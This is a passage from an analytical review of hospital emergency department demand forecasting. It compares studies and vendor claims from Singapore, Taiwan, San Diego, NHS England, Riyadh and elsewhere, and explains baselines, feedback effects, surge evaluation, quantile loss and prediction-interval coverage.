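The margin is hard to interpret because ARIMA had only the previous 168 hours to learn from. One week of data is too little to learn how Mondays usually differ from Saturdays, and the researchers gave ARIMA only a 24-hour pattern. In Tampa, SARIMA's error was 9% lower than that of ARIMA, which had no seasonal pattern. A benchmark with a weekly pattern and the same 18 months of data might have closed much of the gap in Tampere. Three of the researchers own shares in a forecasting company, which is another reason to want a stronger benchmark.

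### Combined forecasts in Singapore

In *High-dimensional point forecast combinations for emergency department demand*, Guo, Loh and colleagues (2025) forecast weekly emergency department cases for all of Singapore, one to 12 weeks ahead, separately for 16 causes such as respiratory infection and diabetes. They used data from 2009 to 2018, fitted 16 single models and combined the forecasts in several ways. For each cause and horizon, they ran 64 Diebold–Mariano tests, comparing each of four simple combinations with each single model. The combinations were significantly more accurate in 53% to 86% of the tests.

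Chance alone would produce about 5%, so combining models clearly helped. But the 16 single models include a plain average of the last eight weeks and a rule that repeats the latest count, and beating most of these models is easier than beating the best one.

The most accurate combination also seems to have used information from the future. It gives each model a weight based on its squared error, e²:

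weight = (1 ÷ e²) ÷ (sum of 1 ÷ e² over all models)

As the paper writes the formula, e is the model's error on the week being forecast. Suppose one model forecasts 100 cases, another forecasts 120, and the actual number is 118. The squared errors are 324 and 4, so the second model gets 99% of the weight and the combined forecast is 119.8. A plain average would be 110. No forecaster could choose those weights in advance, because they depend on the actual number of cases that week.

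The formula may contain a misprint, but the paper also describes these weights as based on "contemporaneous" errors. Checking the published code could settle the question. That combination won all 16 of its tests for each cause and horizon, while the other three won between 38% and 81% of theirs. The version that weights models by their longer record was only slightly better than a plain average. Averaging is therefore a sensible choice for a hospital that already runs several models, and it needs no machine learning.

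### A language model in Taiwan

Language models learn from text, but they can also continue a series of numbers. In *Pre-trained large language models outperform statistics and machine learning forecasting visits*, Yen, Wu and colleagues (2025) used one to forecast daily visits to six Taiwanese hospitals seven days ahead. They trained the models they compared it with on data from 2007 to 2017, with calendar and COVID-19 inputs, and tested all the models on data from 2018 to 2022.

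| Period | Language model's MAPE (95% interval) | LightGBM's MAPE (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | 7.59% (7.20–7.99) | 8.08% (7.67–8.50) |
| During COVID-19 | 9.03% (8.32–9.77) | 10.60% (9.77–11.52) |

The language model's overall error was 6% lower than LightGBM's, but the intervals overlap. Because both models forecast the same days, a paired test such as Diebold–Mariano could still show a difference, but the abstract reports only the intervals.

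Before the pandemic, the language model was not the most accurate. A neural network called TiDE had an error of 5.9%, and Prophet had 6.8%. The language model's lead came from the disrupted years, when the test particularly disadvantaged the other models. The training data did not cover COVID-19, so unless the researchers retrained the models later, none of them could have learned what the COVID-19 inputs meant. A LightGBM model retrained every month, as in Tampere, would have been harder to beat.

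### When should a complex model help?

A forecast can miss because of chance, because the model has the wrong form, or because the researcher had too little data to estimate its weights well. A more complex model can reduce errors of form, but it usually makes estimation harder. For ordinary linear regression with p weights, fitted to n days with independent errors, the trade-off is roughly:

expected squared error = noise variance × (1 + p/n) + squared error from the wrong form

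With one year of daily data, estimating 10 weights raises the typical error by about 1%, and estimating 100 raises it by about 13%. With eight years, estimating 100 weights raises it by less than 2%. These percentages don't apply exactly to trees and neural networks, but the same trade-off does, so a longer record should help them more than it helps a small model.

Complex models should also gain from interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose a public holiday brings a clinic 24 extra patients on a weekday and none at a weekend, and that a year has eight weekday holidays and three weekend ones. A linear model with a single holiday effect would estimate the average, 17.5 extra patients, so its expected count would be 6.5 too low on eight days and 17.5 too high on three. A tree could learn the difference, but these errors total about 105 patients a year, so correcting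 them would cut the MAE by at most 0.3 patients a day. An interaction has to matter on many days to change a yearly average much. An analyst who knows about an interaction can also add it to a linear model by hand.

Extra inputs help only if they contain information that the calendar and recent counts don't. This is why tourist numbers added so little in Mallorca.

The table sets these expectations against the results at five of the hospitals. Errors are MAEs, except in Palma.

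| Forecast | Training data | Simpler method | More complex method | Gain from complexity | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa, daily arrivals | 1 year | SARIMA, 9.60 | XGBoost, 9.61 | 0% | No |
| St Mary's, daily arrivals | About 6 years | Linear regression, 14.27 | Boosting, 14.33 | 0% | Not tested |
| Madinah, hourly arrivals | 6,981 hours | Ridge regression, 3.75 | Neural network, 3.80 | −1% | No |
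| Palma, morning arrivals, 7 days ahead | 1 year for SARIMA, 26 months for the forest | SARIMA, 7.8% | Random forest, 9.0% | −15% | Yes |
| Tampere, hourly occupancy | 1 week for ARIMA, 18 months for LightGBM | ARIMA, 7.78 | LightGBM, 6.63 | 15% | Yes |

The Tampa result fits the explanation well. The models had one year of data and no inputs beyond the calendar and past counts, so there was little for a complex model to find. The study therefore can't show whether XGBoost would still only tie if it were trained on all eight years.

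The Singapore results are also consistent with the formula. Some of the regressions had 224 inputs but only about 365 weeks of initial training data, which by the formula should raise the typical error by at least 27%. A regression on past counts alone did better for almost every cause. The exception was respiratory infection, where weather, pollution and cases of other diseases may have had real predictive value.

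The result at St Mary's is harder to explain because the researchers had about six years of data and varied inputs, yet boosting did not improve forecasts one day ahead. Most of those inputs may have duplicated information already in the calendar and last week's count.

The largest gain from machine learning was at Tampere, where LightGBM achieved nearly all of its advantage over ARIMA using past occupancy alone. Tuominen and colleagues collected 167 inputs, including free beds at 24 facilities and traffic at 33 points, but using all of them together reduced LightGBM's error by less than 1%.

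Complex models might help more with occupancy than with arrivals, because patients tend to stay longer when a department is full, and this interaction occurs every busy day. The other possible explanation is ARIMA's one-week memory. Running a linear regression on the same 18 months of occupancy would help to separate the two. In Madinah, a linear model had the same inputs as the other models, and none of them beat it. Similarly, *Prospective comparison of econometric, machine learning, and foundation models* found that adding XGBoost to a vector autoregression cut the error of boarding forecasts in San Diego by only 0% to 3%, even though boarding also depends on how full the hospital is.

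## How well do the forecasts work in daily use?

Hospitals seldom publish the accuracy of forecasts that managers use, and even less often publish the effect of those forecasts on waiting times. One of the most detailed accounts comes from UC San Diego Health, where researchers scored six methods for four months while managers used one of them. Much of the other public evidence consists of claims by hospitals, governments and software companies.

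### Boarding in San Diego

*Prospective comparison of econometric, machine learning, and foundation models* covers two emergency departments of similar size. La Jolla has about 40,000 visits a year and Hillcrest about 44,000, but the median number of boarding patients was 45.5 at La Jolla and 12 at Hillcrest. From July to October 2024, the researchers retrained their models every morning and forecast boarding one to four days ahead.

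Only the vector autoregression (VAR) went into live use, because it was stable and easy to interpret. An automated email delivered its forecasts at 7:10 each morning to Mission Control, the health system's operations center, with colors marking the levels that call for extra measures. Staff saw only the VAR's forecasts, which they considered at a daily meeting when deciding which discharges to speed up, which patients to transfer and which operations to reschedule.

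The table gives each method's RMSE in boarding patients. The two-week average was Mission Control's default method before the study.

| Method | La Jolla, 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | Hillcrest, 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week average | 14.85 | 14.85 | 14.85 | 14.85 | 6.24 | 6.24 | 6.24 | 6.24 |
| VAR | 8.76 | 10.96 | 12.12 | 12.62 | 5.09 | 5.04 | 5.87 | 5.91 |
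| XGBoost | 10.18 | 13.12 | 13.66 | 12.50 | 5.28 | 6.02 | 6.89 | 7.31 |
| VAR + XGBoost | 8.55 | 10.62 | 12.07 | 12.52 | 5.08 | 5.74 | 5.85 | 5.90 |
| TimesFM | 14.54 | 14.79 | 15.36 | 16.88 | 5.71 | 5.82 | 5.87 | 6.00 |
| TimesFM + XReg | 8.66 | 11.37 | 12.48 | 13.37 | 5.05 | 5.76 | 6.14 | 6.38 |

The VAR beat the two-week average at every horizon. Its lead shrank from 41% one day ahead to 15% four days ahead at La Jolla, and from 18% to 5% at Hillcrest.

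The researchers describe XGBoost at Hillcrest and TimesFM at La Jolla as worse than the average, but in their table both were worse only at three and four days ahead. XGBoost's error at Hillcrest was 15% lower than the average's at one day ahead and 4% lower at two. TimesFM's error at La Jolla was only 2% and 0.4% lower, differences that could easily be luck.

The abstract reports a small gain from adding XGBoost to the VAR, but it doesn't mention that the combination's error was 14% higher than the VAR's for forecasts two days ahead at Hillcrest. The VAR's two-day error there is odd, since it would mean that Hillcrest was slightly easier to forecast two days ahead than one. It could be due to chance or a misprint.

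The two EDs also differed in how much the outside inputs helped. Without them, TimesFM's one-day error at La Jolla was 66% higher than the VAR's, but at Hillcrest its three-day error matched the VAR's. The researchers attribute the difference to clinics referring more of La Jolla's patients, which creates a weekday pattern, and to surgical patients filling more of its beds.

### Would today's count have done as well?

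The two-week average is a weak baseline for boarding. A hospital that is full today will probably still be fairly full tomorrow, but the average gives today's count no more weight than one from 13 days ago. The study has no baseline that repeats today's count, but the VAR's errors allow a rough estimate of how well one would have done.

The earlier formula for errors several days ahead fits the VAR's results at La Jolla closely if φ, the share of a surplus that carries over to the next day, is 0.75. It gives errors of 8.76, 10.95, 12.01 and 12.56. If boarding follows that pattern, the error from repeating today's count for a day h days ahead is:

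RMSE = 8.76 × √[2(1 − φʰ) ÷ (1 − φ²)]

| La Jolla | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's count, estimated RMSE | 9.4 | 12.4 | 14.2 | 15.5 |
| VAR's lead over today's count | 6% | 12% | 15% | 19% |
| VAR's lead over the two-week average | 41% | 26% | 18% | 15% |

Most of the VAR's 41% lead in next-day forecasts may therefore have come from using the latest count. The estimate ignores La Jolla's weekday pattern, which would make today's count a worse guide to tomorrow's, so the VAR's true lead was probably somewhat larger than 6%. The researchers point out that 41% exceeds the 10% to 30% gains typical of arrival forecasts, but the choice of baseline could explain the difference.

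The average's score is also doubtful. The researchers give it the same RMSE at all four horizons because it forecasts the same number for each day, but the actual counts change from day to day, so the errors should differ. They would normally be smaller for tomorrow than for the fourth day.

Accuracy varied considerably by month. At Hillcrest, the average's RMSE was 50.6% lower in its best month, October, than in its worst. At La Jolla, it was 22.3% lower in the best month, September, than in the worst. If Hillcrest had switched from the average to the VAR between its worst month and October, managers might have credited the VAR with halving the error, although the VAR never beat the average there by more than 19%.

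### When staff act on a forecast

When hospital staff act on a forecast, they can change the number it predicted. Suppose the VAR forecasts 60 boarding patients for tomorrow, which would be correct if no one acted. Mission Control responds by speeding up ten discharges, so only 50 patients board. The forecast then looks 10 too high, even though it was useful.

Retraining can then make the next forecast worse. If 50 patients boarded after staff acted on a forecast, the retrained model forecasts 50 the next time the hospital is equally full. If staff act only on forecasts above 55, they do nothing and 60 patients board. A hospital can reduce this problem by recording each action, so that analysts can estimate what would have happened without it.

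The San Diego researchers acknowledge that a feedback loop could have affected their results, but they think the effect was limited because the VAR stayed well calibrated, with most actual counts inside its 80% intervals. This is weak evidence because the intervals are wide. Given the VAR's one-day error at La Jolla, an 80% interval would extend about 11 patients either side of the forecast. Even if staff had removed five boarding patients every day, about 73% of counts would still have fallen inside it.

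A better reason to expect little feedback is that Mission Control opened only in April 2024 and had not settled how to act on the forecasts. For the same reason, the study would probably not have shown that the forecasts reduced boarding. The researchers did not measure this and wrote that an evaluation was under way.

An evaluation at one ED could take years. Suppose Mission Control received the forecasts only in randomly chosen weeks. With φ at 0.75, La Jolla's weekly average would vary by about 10 patients (one standard deviation) for reasons unrelated to the forecasts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real reduction, using the usual 5% significance level, the evaluators would need roughly:

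weeks in each group = 2 × (2.8 × 10 ÷ reduction)²

Detecting a reduction of 10 patients would take 16 weeks with the forecasts and 16 without. Detecting a reduction of five patients, about 11% of La Jolla's median, would take 63 weeks with and 63 without, or nearly two and a half years in all. Adjusting for surgery and hospital occupancy could shorten that time, as could including more hospitals.

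### NHS England's forecasting tool

England has a national forecasting tool, which NHS England began developing in April 2021 with Faculty, an AI company. NHS England has maintained it alone since Faculty's contract ended in April 2023. According to NHS England's *FDP Product Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025), the tool forecasts daily admissions through A&E one to three weeks ahead, using past admissions, temperature and public holidays. It covers individual hospitals, the trusts that run them, regions and the whole country. Since October 2024 it has also forecast arrivals.

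The tool divides admissions by age so that hospitals can, for example, plan children's beds separately. Some of these groups are very small. If a trust expects five admissions a day in one age group, the noise floor is more than a third of that. NHS England reports that operational staff strongly support showing the daily numbers anyway, because they want them for planning.

Users can also display an old forecast over the admissions that followed, so a trust can check the tool against its own records. This is more useful to the trust than a national accuracy figure. One date proves little, so the trust would need to compare the average error of many forecasts with that of a simple rule. Outsiders can't make this check from the published example, because it shows a forecast made on 12 March 2024 for an unnamed trust, and NHS England removed the scale.

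By the winter of 2025–26, the tool had 170 active users a month across 50 organizations, an average of three to four each, according to *Faster treatments and support for health workers as AI tackles A&E bottlenecks*, a December 2025 press release from the UK government. Every NHS trust in England could use the tool at that time. The release names two of the 50 organizations, both integrated care boards, which plan services for an area but do not run hospitals. The number of hospital trusts using the tool may therefore be well below 50.

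The government also claims that the tool is speeding up treatment, but it cites only positive early feedback from staff and gives no figures for accuracy or waiting times. Digital Health's *NHS hospitals using FDP AI tool to predict A&E demand* (2026) notes that all trusts and care boards must join the data platform that hosts the tool and use the platform's core products. Some may adopt the tool because of that instruction, so rising use would not show that it speeds up treatment.

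### "Approximately twice as accurate"

The main public claim about the tool's accuracy is NHS England's statement that it is "approximately twice as accurate" as a baseline model. The statement appears in *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by forecasting A&E admissions*, which probably dates from 2023 because it includes attendance figures for June of that year. NHS England does not specify the baseline, error measure, forecast horizon or test period. It is also unclear whether the claim concerns the nine trusts that piloted the tool, all trusts or the national total.

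If "twice as accurate" means half the error at a typical trust, the baseline was probably weak. Suppose a trust has steady demand averaging 100 emergency admissions a day. Random variation would give even a perfect model a mean absolute error of about 8 patients, while repeating last week's count would give an error of about 11.3. The perfect model would therefore cut this baseline's error by only 29%.

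A model could halve the baseline's error at this trust only if the baseline had an MAE of at least 16. A baseline that ignored the day of the week might have an error that large, and so might one that used last year's count if last year included a lockdown. The lockdown case is relevant because NHS England and Faculty developed the tool between 2021 and 2023.

Halving the error is more plausible for national totals than for a single trust. If England had 10,000 admissions a day, the error from random variation alone would be below 1%, so a good model could beat a simple rule by a much wider margin. But that result would be a poor guide to the accuracy a single trust could expect.

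NHS England does not appear to have published error figures for individual trusts or a later evaluation of the tool. It did review the lessons from 13 independent evaluations of AI products, and noted that some evaluators found a different level of accuracy than the technology company had reported. It recommended allowing at least two years to evaluate a product at several sites.

### Mount Sinai's predictions for individual patients

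In 2025, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, reported a trial of a model that predicts whether an ED patient will need admission. The model was trained on more than a million past visits. For two months, the researchers compared its predictions with triage assessments by more than 500 nurses, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care*. AONL's *Study*, a summary from an American association of nurse leaders, reports that the trial took place in the EDs of six hospitals and that the model performed reliably across them.

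Nurses' judgment is a sensible benchmark because a hospital already has it at no extra cost. The trial tested how well the model identified patients who would be admitted, but not whether they reached a ward sooner. The researchers hope that earlier warning will reduce boarding.

Earlier warning helps only if the hospital can free a bed earlier. Suppose a doctor requests a bed at 4 p.m. and the patient boards for four hours before reaching the ward at 8 p.m. If a prediction prompts the doctor to request the bed at 2 p.m. but none comes free until 8 p.m., the patient still waits just as long. A hospital that counts boarding from the request would record six hours instead of four. An evaluation should therefore also measure the total time from when the patient arrives at the hospital to when they reach the ward.

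Feedback could also make a patient-level model look more accurate than it is. A doctor who sees a 90% chance of admission may be more willing to admit a borderline patient, which would make the prediction come true. In San Diego, feedback more likely made the model look less accurate, since staff would try to prevent the boarding it forecast.

Taylor and colleagues studied another tool for individual patients, software that helps nurses decide how urgent each case is. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Cheng, 2026) reports that nurses using the software identified patients who needed critical care more accurately, and that patients moved through the department faster. This is evidence that the software improves triage decisions, but it does not show how well forecasts of patient numbers work.

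### A 42% shorter wait in Riyadh

In October 2026, King Faisal Specialist Hospital and Research Centre (KFSH) in Riyadh announced that it could forecast ED demand 24 hours ahead, up from 12, and that the time from arrival to seeing a doctor had fallen by about 42%. KFSH credits AI with both changes in the title of the French version (KFSH, 2026), but in the English title it only links them with the word "as".

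The hospital reports neither its forecast error nor a starting date for the 42% reduction. Anyone can forecast further ahead, usually with larger errors, so doubling the horizon is not an improvement in accuracy.

The announcement's other figures suggest a different explanation for the shorter wait. The time from arrival to triage fell by 24%, and from triage to seeing a doctor by 47%. For the total to fall by 42%, nearly nine-tenths of the time saved must have come after triage. Patients at that stage often need a treatment space, and spaces would have been easier to find if fewer boarding patients were occupying them.

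The median boarding time fell from more than 13 hours in 2023 to 3.2 hours in mid-2025. If 30 patients a day each boarded for 13 hours, they would occupy about 16 spaces at any moment (30 × 13 ÷ 24), compared with four if they each boarded for 3.2 hours.

The hospital credits this mainly to changes in how it works. KFSHRC (2025) describes a redesign of the whole process, supported by the AI-equipped command center. Staff discharged patients earlier in the morning, prepared their medicines faster and sped up laboratory tests and scans. In another announcement from October 2026, KFSH calls technology only part of the solution.

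The hospital also began admitting stable patients directly from its outpatient clinics. Those patients no longer board in the ED, so they no longer count toward its median. If they used to wait longer than others because their cases were less urgent, removing them would lower the median even if nobody else got a bed sooner.

Forecasting may have contributed to the fall in boarding, since KFSHRC (2024) already described using AI to predict patient numbers. The new 24-hour horizon is a less likely cause, because boarding had already fallen by mid-2025 and the hospital does not say when it introduced the longer horizon.

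### GE HealthCare's results at Duke and Queen's

GE HealthCare, an American medical technology company, launched software in September 2026 that forecasts shortages of hospital capacity up to 72 hours ahead. Duke Health in North Carolina and The Queen's Health Systems in Hawaii will be the first to install it, according to *GE HealthCare Launches CareIntellect for Operations* (Pennic, 2026), so the product had no record of daily use at a customer's hospital when it launched. One of its two models forecasts pressure on wards and other units. GE HealthCare's *Leveraging AI to predict hospital chaos before it happens* still presented that model as research in 2025.

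GE HealthCare's published results for Duke and Queen's come from an older product, Command Center. The company claims that Duke predicted its staffing needs up to 14 days ahead with "95% accuracy" but does not define the term. If it means an average error of 5% in the number of occupied beds, the result is not remarkable, because Fattouh and colleagues had smaller errors in Freiburg when forecasting much further ahead. An error of 5% in the number of extra nurses needed on each ward would be much more impressive.

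Becker's Hospital Review's *Driving system agility, enterprise-wide change* reports that "variance in staffing needs" at Duke fell from 7.3% to 1.1%. The phrase could mean the gap between planned and required staff, or how much requirements changed from day to day. Only the first would measure forecast accuracy.

The table sets out what each hospital's main results compare.

| Hospital | Reported result | Compared with | Other possible causes |
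|---|---|---|---|
| King Faisal | Boarding time down 75% | 2023 | Direct admissions, earlier discharges, faster tests |
| King Faisal | Time to see a doctor down 42% | Not stated | Less boarding |
| Duke | Temporary labor down 50% | 2020 | End of the pandemic, new system for assigning beds |
| Queen's | Length of ED stay down 41.2% | Not clearly stated | New operations center |

Duke's comparison is particularly weak. GE HealthCare measures the fall in temporary labor "since 2020", the first year of the pandemic, when staffing needs were unusual, so temporary labor might have fallen afterwards without new software. At Queen's, GE HealthCare reports that ED stays became shorter while the number of ED admissions stayed steady, which makes it less likely that a fall in demand explains the shorter stays. But Queen's had also opened a new operations center, and better coordination there could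 have shortened stays without any forecast.

*The CARE Framework* (Varghese, 2026) favors AI command centers, but the limitations it lists include unreliable source data and the difficulty of attributing financial returns to the centers.

Comparison with a similar hospital that lacks the technology would help allow for seasons and changes in medical practice. Some of the evaluations that NHS England reviewed made this comparison. If boarding fell from six hours to four at a hospital with a command center and from six to five at a similar hospital without one, the center could account for about one hour of the reduction. That hour would still include the effects of new staff, alerts and discharge rules. To measure the forecast's own effect, the hospital would have to keep all of those in place and vary only whether staff see the forecast.

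## Can the models foresee unusually busy days?

Hospitals most need warning of their busiest days, but forecasts tend to be too low on those days. Part of the shortfall comes from how researchers train the models. The rest would remain even in the best possible forecast, because every surge is partly due to chance. A model can still help if it gives the probability of a surge as well as a single best estimate of demand.

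### One surge in 30 days

Suppose a clinic sees 160 patients on one day of a 30-day month and 100 on each of the others. Three of the days, including the busy one, came just after local schools reported flu outbreaks. A forecaster using only those reports could at best conclude that such a day has a one-in-three chance of bringing 160 patients.

The table compares three ways of forecasting the flu-report days. All three forecast 100 patients on the other 27 days.

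| Forecast on flu-report days | Misses on those days | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0, 0, 60 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| 120 | 20, 20, 40 | 2.7 | 8.9 |
| 160 | 60, 60, 0 | 4.0 | 15.5 |

The forecast that does not use the flu reports has the lowest MAE, but it misses the surge completely. The forecast of 120 has the lowest RMSE, but it would leave the clinic with 40 more patients than it planned for. The third forecast scores worst on both measures, although it is the only one that prepares the clinic for the surge.

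More data would not change this ranking. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that the mean of the possible outcomes minimizes squared error and the median minimizes absolute error. For three equally likely outcomes of 100, 100 and 160, the mean is 120 and the median is 100. A model trained on either measure therefore combines a possible surge and the ordinary days that looked just like it beforehand into one forecast.

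### A missed surge at an Australian hospital

*Early predicting of hospital admission using machine learning algorithms*, a January 2026 study of ward admissions, trained XGBoost and an LSTM to minimize squared error and tested them and a SARIMA-type model on the last 180 days of the record. XGBoost had the lowest mean absolute error for daily totals, 6.63 admissions, compared with 8.14 from repeating the previous week's counts.

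In the worst week, all three models forecast too few patients, and their forecasts varied much less than the actual counts. The mean absolute error that week was 14.0 for the LSTM, 14.3 for XGBoost and 16.0 for the SARIMA-type model. The models also underestimated the worst week for the most complex cases, with errors between six and eight, when such cases average about 16 a day.

Chance can't explain the first of these weeks. With about 64 admissions a day, random variation typically moves a weekly average by only three patients a day (√64 ÷ √7). Demand must have really risen, yet XGBoost's MAE over the whole test was only 3% above the noise floor. If XGBoost had foreseen the surge and missed by the usual 6.4 patients a day that week, its overall MAE would have fallen by:

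(14.3 − 6.4) × 7 ÷ 180 = 0.3 patients

A hospital that chose between models by MAE would hardly notice whether one of them could foresee such a week.

### Why a perfect forecast looks too low on busy days

It is tempting to test a model by picking out the busiest days and checking its errors on those. This test is unfair to good forecasts, because the busiest days are partly the ones on which chance added patients. For a forecast that uses all the available information, and counts that follow a bell curve, the average shortfall is:

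average shortfall = (1 − R²) × (actual count − average count)

Suppose a clinic averages 100 patients a day, and even the best possible forecast can explain only half the daily variation (an R² of 0.5). On days when 140 patients come, that forecast will have predicted 120 on average, with the other 20 due to unpredictable variation.

Lerch and colleagues ran a simulation comparing an ideal forecast, which explained a third of the variation, with a deliberately bad one that was always 2.5 standard deviations higher. Over all cases, the ideal forecast's MAE was 0.64 standard deviations and the bad one's was 2.51. In the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the bad forecast did better, with an MAE of 1.16 against 1.35. Judging forecasts only on unusually busy days can therefore reward a model that always predicts too many patients.

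*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) addresses this problem by grouping days according to the model's forecast. A manager would take all the days with a forecast of about 120 and check whether the actual counts averaged about 120. If they averaged 130, the model really does underestimate busy days.

### Waiting and boarding in Alabama

In *An Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Predicting Emergency Department Overcrowding*, researchers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham used a partner hospital's records from 2019 to 2023 to test several forecasts of the number of people in the waiting room six hours ahead. The average was 18, with a standard deviation of 9.8. To test the forecasts under extreme crowding, the researchers picked out hours when the number was at least one, two or three standard deviations above the average.

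The third column uses the formula above with the best model's R² of 0.56. It assumes the counts follow a bell curve, so it is only a rough guide.

| People waiting | Best model's MAE | Shortfall expected from an ideal forecast | XGBoost's MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hours | 4.2 | | 4.6 |
| 28 or more | 6.2 | 6.6 | |
| 38 or more | 10.2 | 10.2 | 13.9 |
| 48 or more | 15.6 | 14.1 | 19.6 |

The best model, a transformer, had errors in crowded hours close to those of an ideal forecast with the same R². Its larger errors in those hours are therefore not evidence that it handles surges badly. To reduce them, the researchers would need inputs that explain more of the variation.

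XGBoost's error was 10% larger than the transformer's across all hours, but 37% larger when 38 or more people were waiting. The transformer can't have done better at busy times simply by always forecasting high, because it was also more accurate overall.

The paper's description of the transformer as performing well under extreme crowding is too favorable. If 50 people were waiting, a typical forecast would have been about 34. Staff would have known to expect a crowded evening, but not how crowded it would be.

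The team's forecasts of boarding seem more reliable at busy times. In *Deep Learning-Based Forecasting of Boarding Patient Counts to Address Emergency Department Overcrowding* (2025), one version of the model had a mean absolute error of 4.4 patients over all hours and 4.1 in hours with 40 or more patients boarding. The error was 4.6 in hours with 51 or more and 7.2 in hours with 62 or more. The researchers conclude that the model becomes more accurate when the department is crowded.

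A more likely explanation is that the test period was unusually crowded, so 40 boarding patients was no longer extreme. *An Integrated Forecasting Prototype for Emergency Department Boarding Time* (Vural, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), the team's later study of the same hospital, supports this. In that study, 37% of the test hours exceeded a threshold set one standard deviation above the average boarding time. If boarding times followed a bell curve and the test period were ordinary, about 16% would.

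An earlier version of the boarding-count study, *Deep Learning-Based Forecasting of Boarding Patient Counts to Address ED Overcrowding* (Vural, Ozaydin and colleagues, 2025), had a much more striking result. It reported an MAE of 2.10 patients for a neural network called N-BEATSx, and 2.06 in the most crowded hours. The journal version does not include that model.

An MAE of 2.10 patients is hard to believe for a forecast six hours ahead. The hospital has about 29 boarding patients at a time, and they board for roughly ten hours, so about 17 new patients start boarding every six hours. Random variation in that number alone would cause an average error of about three patients. N-BEATSx can forecast several hours at once, so its score may be an average over one to six hours ahead, which would be easier than forecasting only the sixth hour.

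The 2026 study forecast how long patients would board, and it shows that surges are harder to predict further in advance. Its errors are in minutes.

| Average boarding time | MAE, 6 hours ahead | MAE, 24 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| All test hours | 94 | 157 |
| 15.3 hours or more | 102 | 179 |
| 20.2 hours or more | 144 | 281 |
| 25.2 hours or more | 187 | 390 |

R² fell from 0.8 for forecasts made six hours ahead to 0.5 for those made 24 hours ahead. According to the formula, even an ideal forecast with those R² values would miss a fifth of a surge at six hours and half of it at 24 hours.

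These errors make the forecasts look somewhat better than they are, because each crowded-hours figure comes from whichever of five models did best in that group. The last row is also weak evidence, since only 1.2% of test hours were that extreme. If the test set was 15% of the record, as in the boarding-count study, that is about 67 hours, perhaps from only one or two periods of extreme crowding.

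### Prediction intervals and quantile loss

A model can forecast a range instead of a single number. An 80% prediction interval usually runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so the patient count should fall below the range on one day in ten and above it on one day in ten.

To learn a percentile, a model needs a different penalty for its errors. The Australian researchers suggest penalizing underestimates more heavily, and quantile loss, also called pinball loss, does this. For an actual count *y* and a forecast *f* of quantile *q* (0.9 for the 90th percentile):

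loss = q × (y − f) if the forecast was too low

loss = (1 − q) × (f − y) if the forecast was too high

With q = 0.9, the loss is 9 when a forecast is 10 patients too low and 1 when it is 10 patients too high. Raising the forecast by one patient reduces the total loss by 0.9 for each day it was too low and adds 0.1 for each day it was too high. The total is therefore lowest when the forecast is too high nine times as often as it is too low, so the best forecast is the 90th percentile. With q = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error, and the best forecast is the median, as it is for absolute error.

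In the 30-day example, the average loss at q = 0.9 is 1.8 for the forecast of 100, 1.3 for 120 and 0.4 for 160. The forecast of 160 has the worst MAE but scores best here because the chance of a surge is one in three, well above the one-in-ten chance of higher demand that a forecast at q = 0.9 should leave.

Changing the loss function doesn't help if the model has no warning signs to learn from. Without the flu reports, every day in the example would have the same one-in-30 chance of a surge, and the 90th percentile would be 100 every day.

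### Checking an 80% interval over 100 days

Coverage is the share of days on which the actual count fell inside the interval:

coverage = days inside the interval ÷ all days

A correct 80% interval should contain the actual patient count on about 80 days out of 100. If the days are independent, the number of days it does so has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4, so anything from 72 to 88, or two standard deviations either side of 80, is consistent with a correct interval.

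A 100-day test is a weak check on an 80% prediction interval. An interval that contains only 70% of counts in the long run would still contain at least 72 of the 100, enough to pass, about 37% of the time. Over 1,000 days, the acceptable range narrows to between 77.5% and 82.5%. Surges often last several days, so misses cluster and the acceptable range is wider for both test lengths.

A hospital worried about surges should count the days above the forecast interval separately from the days below it. With an 80% interval, about 10 days out of 100 should be above, though chance could produce anything from 4 to 16. If 20 days were above and none below, the interval would still have perfect coverage, but a hospital that staffed to its upper limit would run short twice as often as planned.

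An interval can have good coverage and still be too wide to be useful. For example, San Diego's 80% intervals were about 22 patients wide at La Jolla. Quantile loss accounts for both coverage and width. It penalizes an unnecessarily wide interval because the upper limit is too high and the lower limit too low on most days.

### Surges already on their way

The system that King and colleagues built at University College London Hospitals (2022) forecasts a probability distribution for the number of admissions among patients already in the emergency department. For example, 30 patients might be there at 4 p.m., five with a 0.9 chance of admission within eight hours, ten with a 0.4 chance and fifteen with a 0.1 chance. The expected number of admissions is 4.5 + 4 + 1.5 = 10. A patient with admission probability p adds p(1 − p) to the variance, which totals 4.2 across all 30 patients.

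If the system predicts an average of four more admissions among people who have yet to arrive, and the number of these admissions follows a Poisson distribution, they add 4 to the variance. The expected total is then 14 admissions, with a standard deviation of √8.2 ≈ 2.9 and a 90th percentile of about 18.

If five more very sick patients were in the department, each with a 0.9 chance of admission, the expected total would rise to 18.5 and the 90th percentile to about 22. A forecast based on the calendar would not change. But the warning comes only once the patients have arrived, a few hours before they need beds.

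The researchers tested the distributions on 97 days from December 2019 to March 2020 by checking where each actual count fell within the predicted range. The distributions matched the actual counts well, but the eight-hour forecasts were slightly too low, which is worse for surge planning than being slightly too high. The error apparently arose because patients were admitted sooner than the system predicted.

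The pandemic then changed how quickly patients moved through the department, so the researchers estimated the time to admission from only the latest six weeks of data. The version in daily use updated that estimate every night. Because the hospital also opened a same-day emergency care service in late 2020, the team trained the live models only on data from about then onward. The 2025 *patientflow* software makes this approach available to other hospitals.

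Ambulance data can give a little more notice. *Real-time forecasting of emergency department arrivals using prehospital data* describes a Poisson model that continuously updates its forecast with information from prehospital services. The model was more accurate than methods that used only the time and date, particularly when many patients were arriving.

### Hourly arrivals in Wales

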